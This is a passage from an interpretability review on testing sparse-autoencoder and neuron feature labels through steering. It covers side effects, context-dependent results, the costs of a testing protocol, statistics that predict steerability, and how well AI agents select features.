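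This reply also defends labels that name a fixed piece of information. Suppose removing a feature for France always lowers the logit of "France" by 3 and also changes the logits of other words by a total length of 4, each time in a direction perpendicular to the previous ones. Each effect then has a length of 5, and the cosine between any two of them is 9/25, or 0.36. FEGA would not classify this as a ray, although the label predicts the fall in "France" perfectly. Hoang and colleagues point out that the side effects of removing such a feature could plausibly depend on the prompt's grammar, so that the logit of "Japan" rises in one sentence and that of "Spanish" in another.

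Some evidence suggests that the effect on the labelled word is often reliable. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that are active on only one token of the vocabulary, which makes their labels easy to check. They analysed 3.9 million features from six models. Deleting a feature lowered the logit of its token in 178 of 208 layer conditions. These results are for whole layers, so deleting a feature may still raise the logit in individual prompts. They also concern only the simplest features an SAE can have.

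If steering a feature has different effects in different prompts, a researcher can argue that the feature still plays the same role, but this defends the label only if the label lets researchers predict what should change in each prompt. Otherwise, a researcher could explain away any surprising result in the same way. The labels "copies a word from earlier in the prompt" and "AI self-disclaimer" both allow such predictions. So if amplifying the "AI self-disclaimer" feature reduces disclaimers while the text stays coherent, that counts against the label.

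### Steering one concept without changing others

A label can also correctly predict a feature's main effect but leave out its effects on unrelated concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how common this is, using artificial sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, in the present tense, positive and about science.

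They trained SAEs on these sentences in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Judged by activation, most features tracked only one concept, so labels based on activation would have looked good. They then steered with the best feature for each concept, chosen by its estimated effect on the output, because Arad and colleagues had found that the features that detect a concept often don't produce it. They used simple classifiers on the model's final layer to measure how much every concept changed.

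Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its own concept with its effects on the others:

selectivity = |change in the target concept| / sum of |changes in unrelated concepts|

The changes are measured in log-probability. A related measure, independence, compares a concept's response to its own feature with its response to the features for other concepts.

| SAE | Pythia-70M, selectivity | Pythia-70M, independence | Gemma-2-2B, selectivity | Gemma-2-2B, independence |
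|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.21 (0.47) |
| TopK | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.21 (0.75) |
| SSAE (trained on differences between pairs of sentences) | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.22 (0.29) |

These scores are averages, with the best score in brackets, for training data in which the concepts were almost uncorrelated. With a selectivity of 0.25, the unrelated concepts together change four times as much as the target. That total covers up to nine other concept values, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", so each would change by roughly half as much as the target on average. The best scores show that some concepts are much easier to steer without changing the others.

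Despite these side effects, Mueller and colleagues could predict the effect of steering with two features at once by adding the features' separate effects. The R² was between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They call such features disjoint because each seems to act on its own part of the model's state.

Disjoint features need not be independent. Suppose a sentiment feature raises the positive-sentiment score by 2 and the past-tense score by 1, and a tense feature raises the past-tense score by 2. Steering with both raises the past-tense score by 3, the sum of their separate effects, but steering with the sentiment feature always affects tense too.

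Because of side effects like these, the result of a steering test depends on the prompts. If every test prompt already leads the model to write in the past tense, the sentiment feature will seem to affect only sentiment. The side effect would appear only on other prompts, perhaps after researchers have accepted the label.

The study used short generated sentences and steered each feature at five times its maximum activation, so its averages may not apply to weaker steering or to SAEs trained on ordinary text.

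### A stress test on Llama 3.1

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and found that the basic method worked. When they amplified a layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for regret, lists and hypothetical statements also behaved as their labels suggested.

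For other features, the effect of steering depended on the layer, the steering strength or the context. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, while steering in late layers often had little effect. Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 had the same label, "references to coffee", but they were activated by different text and had different effects when steered.

Small changes in strength sometimes produced odd results. On the prompt "My favorite sport is", the model normally chose baseball. Amplifying a tennis feature changed the answer to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature for coffee and health made the model choose coffee at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at strength 6. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at strengths 2, 5 and 10.

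Ronge and colleagues say that they lacked the resources for a representative sample and offer these cases as a warning against generalising from successful ones. They kept the random seed fixed and compared single completions, so some of the changes could be due to chance. If baseball and soccer are both likely answers, for example, almost any small change to the model's activations might switch the output from one to the other. Generating many completions at each steering strength would show whether the tennis feature makes soccer more likely.

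The results on context are easier to interpret, because several of them suggest a better label. The "references to coffee" feature in layer 29 is also active on "coffin". Suppressing it on a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to respond to the letters "coff" and to promote words that begin with them. Similarly, a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" is active on "exposure" in photography, and suppressing it removed the word from a sentence about camera settings.

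Both features look inconsistent when judged by the meanings in their labels, but quite consistent if they represent strings of letters or particular words. Steering the coffee feature only on prompts about drinks would probably have seemed to confirm its label. The funeral prompt showed the mistake because it called for a word with the same letters but a different meaning.

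## What a fuller test involves and costs

A much fuller check than the usual steering run takes about an hour on a laptop for one label on a small model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set out such a check as a protocol for reading their grid. The researcher varies one feature's strength across a range, steers it jointly with others, and compares the results with those of random pushes of equal size. The computation becomes unmanageable only when someone wants to test every combination of features in an SAE.

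### Running the grid on one label

The researcher should first turn the label into a prediction. If the label "AI self-disclaimer" is right, amplifying the feature should make disclaimers more common when users ask the model about itself, suppressing it should make them rarer, and neither should change unrelated answers, such as a soup recipe. The prompts must also allow the disclaimer rate to rise or fall. Qwen already disclaims in 87.5% of unsteered answers to questions about what it is, so amplification could hardly raise the rate there. It could raise the rate on the eight held-out introspective prompts, where the unsteered rate was 23%.

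The sweep steers the feature alone at several positive and negative strengths, with a coherence check at each. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sort the results into monotonic responses, mode switches and breakdowns. Their rule for a mode switch requires that, at some strength, the feature's typical words are at least 30 percentage points rarer than at their peak, the loop-and-length rules flag fewer than 10% of answers, and the average surprise is less than twice the unsteered level. These thresholds alone would also catch a feature whose words simply disappear when it is suppressed, so the rule needs to require a non-monotonic response as well. It would work better if it replaced the surprise limit, which favours repetitive text, with a minimum diversity ratio, and counted the behaviour named in the label instead of typical nouns.

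The sweep doesn't settle whether the disclaimer feature's label is right. The readable part of the sweep is consistent with the label, but most of the text at +500 is damaged, and the study has no measurements between 0 and +500. Testing five strengths in that range, with 12 answers to each of the eight questions about what Qwen is, would fill the gap and require 480 answers.

The next step is to steer several features together, on both target and unrelated prompts. The protocol combines high-ranking features whose decoder directions are nearly at right angles, and reports the cosines between them and the length of their sum. For a fair comparison, testers also need to steer the strongest feature in the set alone, at the same total strength. The published joint-steering results for Qwen are counts of philosophical nouns and invented codes, so they can't confirm or correct a label about disclaimers.

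The last step is to repeat the measurements with random directions of equal size, again counting the labelled behaviour as well as broken text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen in five random directions at strengths including +500, but they report no disclaimer rates for them. If a random push of that size also removes half the disclaimers, the drop from steering the disclaimer feature is very weak evidence about what that feature does.

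The protocol does not specify how each result should change a label, but the evidence so far suggests these rules.

| Result | What to do with the label |
|---|---|
| The named behaviour rises and falls with strength, in readable text | Keep it, and record the strengths and prompts tested |
| The behaviour reverses in readable text and another replaces it | Limit the label to the strengths where it holds, or replace it with one that covers both behaviours |
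| The behaviour reverses only where the text is broken | Keep the label up to that strength and ignore the rest |
| Suppressing the set removes the behaviour, but an equal push on any one member doesn't | Narrow it to "one of several features that support this behaviour" |
| The same words or style appear in readable answers to unrelated prompts | Widen it beyond the original topic |
| Random directions or unrelated features of equal size have the same effect | Drop the claim about output, and keep the label only for the text that activates the feature |

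For now, it is safest to treat "AI self-disclaimer" as a description of some of the text that activates the feature. There is no published evidence that the feature can be used to add disclaimers.

### Both signs of steering

Testing only one sign would halve the work. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried to predict which sign would be informative from how saturated the model's typical vocabulary was without steering. On Gemma, the most saturated model, joint steering did damage mainly under amplification. Before running the joint test on Llama, they predicted that the damage would again come mainly under amplification and that the text would stay coherent.

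On Llama, the damage appeared with both positive and negative steering. The diversity ratio on procedural prompts fell to 0.30 at −10 and 0.42 at +10, whereas steering the top feature alone at +10 had left it at 1.09. The paper counts the rule as right on one of three models and recommends testing both signs.

Testing only suppression or only amplification on Llama would have missed a difference between them. Under suppression, a push of the same size on the top feature alone reduced diversity as much as joint steering did. Under amplification, the same-size push left the ratio at 0.79 and random directions left it at 0.94, so the size of the push doesn't fully explain the damage from joint steering. The loop-and-length rules flagged none of the jointly steered answers at +10.

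### Counting the answers

The screen of 50 Qwen features required 48 answers per feature at each of five strengths, or 12,000 in all. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran their experiments on an Apple laptop, where a sweep of about 600 answers took half an hour. At that speed, the screen would take about ten hours.

A fuller test of one label might include a single-feature sweep and a joint sweep (240 answers each), the strongest member at equal size with both signs (96), and five random directions with both signs (480). These 1,056 answers would take about 53 minutes to generate. On Llama-3.1-8B, where generating 2,000 answers took about nine hours, they would take nearly five hours. The answers from the random directions don't depend on the feature, so a researcher can reuse them for any set tested at the same layer with the same size of push.

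With only 48 answers at each strength, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Answers to the same prompt also tend to resemble one another, which makes the true margin wider. For Qwen's unsteered disclaimer rate of 87.5%, the 95% interval is 79.4% to 92.7% if all 96 answers are treated as independent. Resampling whole prompts instead widens it to 77.1% to 96.9%.

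Sweeping every feature in a dictionary of 32,768 would take about 7.9 million answers, or nine months on the same laptop, but it would be reasonable for a group with a cluster. *Neuron Persona Library* already reports an experiment about a quarter as large, with 1,891,603 answers. It pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, asked the model "Who are you?", and lowered the strength whenever the answer was incoherent. In 34,220 of the 884,736 answers kept, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

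That experiment used only one prompt and one reply at each steering strength so that it could cover every neuron. The researchers warn that about a third of replies under strong steering change when only the batch (the group of prompts the computer processes together) changes. When they reran 580 clear personas in three batch layouts, 536 reproduced. A catalogue like this is good for finding candidates, but each one needs testing with several prompts and repeated replies before anyone can trust a label based on it.

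### Choosing which features to combine

Testing every combination of features is impractical when features are steered jointly. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and sweeping just the triples at 240 answers each would take 4.7 million answers. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs. Researchers therefore have to choose which sets to test, and their choice affects what the test can find.

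The protocol favors features whose decoder directions are at right angles, which makes the size of the joint push easy to interpret. But this excludes features with similar decoder directions, which are obvious candidates for replacing one another because they add nearly the same thing to the residual stream. Finding no compensation under the protocol therefore doesn't rule out compensation among near-duplicates.

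In a stepwise search, the researcher tests the labelled feature with each of the other 49, keeps the partner that adds most to the effect, and tests that pair with each of the remaining 48. This takes 97 sets instead of 19,600, or 4,656 answers at one strength. The researcher then needs to retest the winning set on fresh answers, because the search favours sets that scored well by chance. The search can also miss the clearest case of compensation, in which any one of three features is enough to produce a disclaimer. Suppressing any two of them then changes nothing, so the first round of tests can't identify the right partner.

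Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by removing many randomly chosen features at once. But they measured next-token scores, and testing a label about disclaimers or tone requires whole answers.

### Predicting side effects before steering

If it is impractical to run full tests on every feature, statistics that are easy to compute might show which features to test. Duan tried this with the 300 features per model whose consistency across passages the previous section described. The statistics include how often a feature is active, which other features are active alongside it, how directly its decoder direction changes token scores, and how similar that direction is to its neighbours, which Duan calls crowding.

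A linear model used these statistics to predict, for features outside its training data, how consistent the effect of steering is and how many features in a later SAE steering disturbs. Duan then used the predictions to pick "clean" and "messy" groups of 25 to 32 features and steered both groups on fresh text.

| Model | Rank correlation, consistency | Rank correlation, features disturbed | Consistency, clean and messy groups | Features disturbed per unit of effect, clean and messy groups |
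|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71 (no clear difference) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.174, 0.214 (no clear difference) | 0.433, 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.220, 0.212 (no clear difference) | 0.21, 0.28 |

The correlations between predicted and measured values are high enough to rank features roughly. They use a version of consistency that also penalises effects in opposite directions. The practical benefit is mixed. On Llama, the clean group disturbed about a quarter fewer later features for the same effect, but its effects were no more consistent than the messy group's.

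The statistic that best predicted steering results also differed between models, so a researcher with a new SAE would have to steer a few hundred features before predicting results for the rest. The main experiments steered one feature at a time at a single strength, so they did not test whether effects reverse at other strengths or how features act together. Steering a feature can also produce a clean effect even when the feature's label is wrong.

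### Predicting how hard to push

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, predicted how much steering a feature needs. They steered refusal-related features at eight positive strengths and recorded the lowest one that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety prompts. Measuring this takes 800 answers per feature, so even a rough prediction could save a lot of work.

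Features in crowded parts of the dictionary generally needed less steering. The rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at −0.55, and was between −0.16 and −0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer and the measure of crowding. Given one feature that was easy to steer and one that was hard, choosing the more crowded one picked out the easy one 61% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

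Crowding explained almost none of the variation in the steering strength itself, so it can help in choosing which features to try first but not what strength to use. The relationship disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, and on Qwen3-8B crowding could not rank the features that responded. Measurement error may hide part of the relationship, because the keyword count found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified.

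Crowding may make features easier to steer, but it can also increase side effects. Duan found that crowded features disturbed more later features in GPT-2 and had less consistent effects in Pythia. Khan and colleagues leave side effects to future work, but their explanation for easy steering gives a reason to expect them. A push along one direction is also a partial push along similar ones. The neighbours of easy-to-steer features were about 3.4 times as aligned with an average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. Some of this difference results from the method, because the average comes from the selected features.

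If the explanation is right, a crowded feature can pass a steering test largely because of directions it shares with its neighbours, so passing is weaker evidence for its own label. Choosing the features that are easiest to steer would make labels look more accurate than they are.

### What AI agents can do so far

AI agents could take over much of the labour, and Tan and colleagues provide the best measurement of how well agents choose features. The researchers gave ten agents 20 concepts each, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and a tool that measured activations on up to 64 texts per request. They scored each submitted feature on how highly it ranked on the concept's texts, how well it separated them from similar texts, and how well it steered.

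Kimi K3 had the highest average of any agent, 65.82, compared with 85.56 for features chosen by human experts. The gap between the experts and the best agent was widest on steering, where the experts scored 57.75 and the agent 31.47. A judge model rated the concept's presence from 0 to 4. The best agent's features raised that rating by about 1.3 points over the comparison texts, and the experts' features raised it by about 2.3.

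This comparison favours the experts. Some of their features came from public steering presets, so people had probably chosen them because they steer well. The agents saw only activations, and an agent with a steering tool might close much of the gap. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements. This would matter for the grid too, because an agent that mistakes repetitive text for a new voice would make that mistake thousands of times.

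### Selecting on both activation and output

Researchers can avoid some bad labels by looking at what a unit contributes before they name it. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes features that the usual descriptions cannot distinguish because they are active on the same prompt. Inhibiting one of them doesn't stop the model from answering "green", so it isn't a cause of that answer. The update proposes examining the later features each one connects to most strongly, using connection weights adjusted for how often the features are active together. This could reveal a misleading label without steering, though it depends on good labels for the later features.

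Recent work applies the same idea to individual neurons. Each neuron in the layers concerned adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can study both what activates the neuron and what it adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output shows what these seemingly unrelated contexts have in common, but an automated description of its activations never mentions John.

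They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for safety tasks using top-activating passages, automated descriptions and a readout of each neuron's contribution to the output. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

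*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. Its descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron fires in a passage, but the comparison is with random text, which seldom contains near misses. A more demanding test removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a model had simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. This is a causal test of whether the description captures when the neuron fires, but it does not test a description of what the neuron's output does.

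Neurons are part of the model itself, so testing them also avoids the doubt about whether an SAE dictionary trained on a base model fits an assistant. They still need a sweep and a joint test, because later layers process a vector from a neuron like any other, and Hewitt has shown that one vector can have different effects at different strengths. The sign still matters too. The "John" neuron promotes the name when its activation is negative, so a researcher who only increased its activation would steer the model away from "John".
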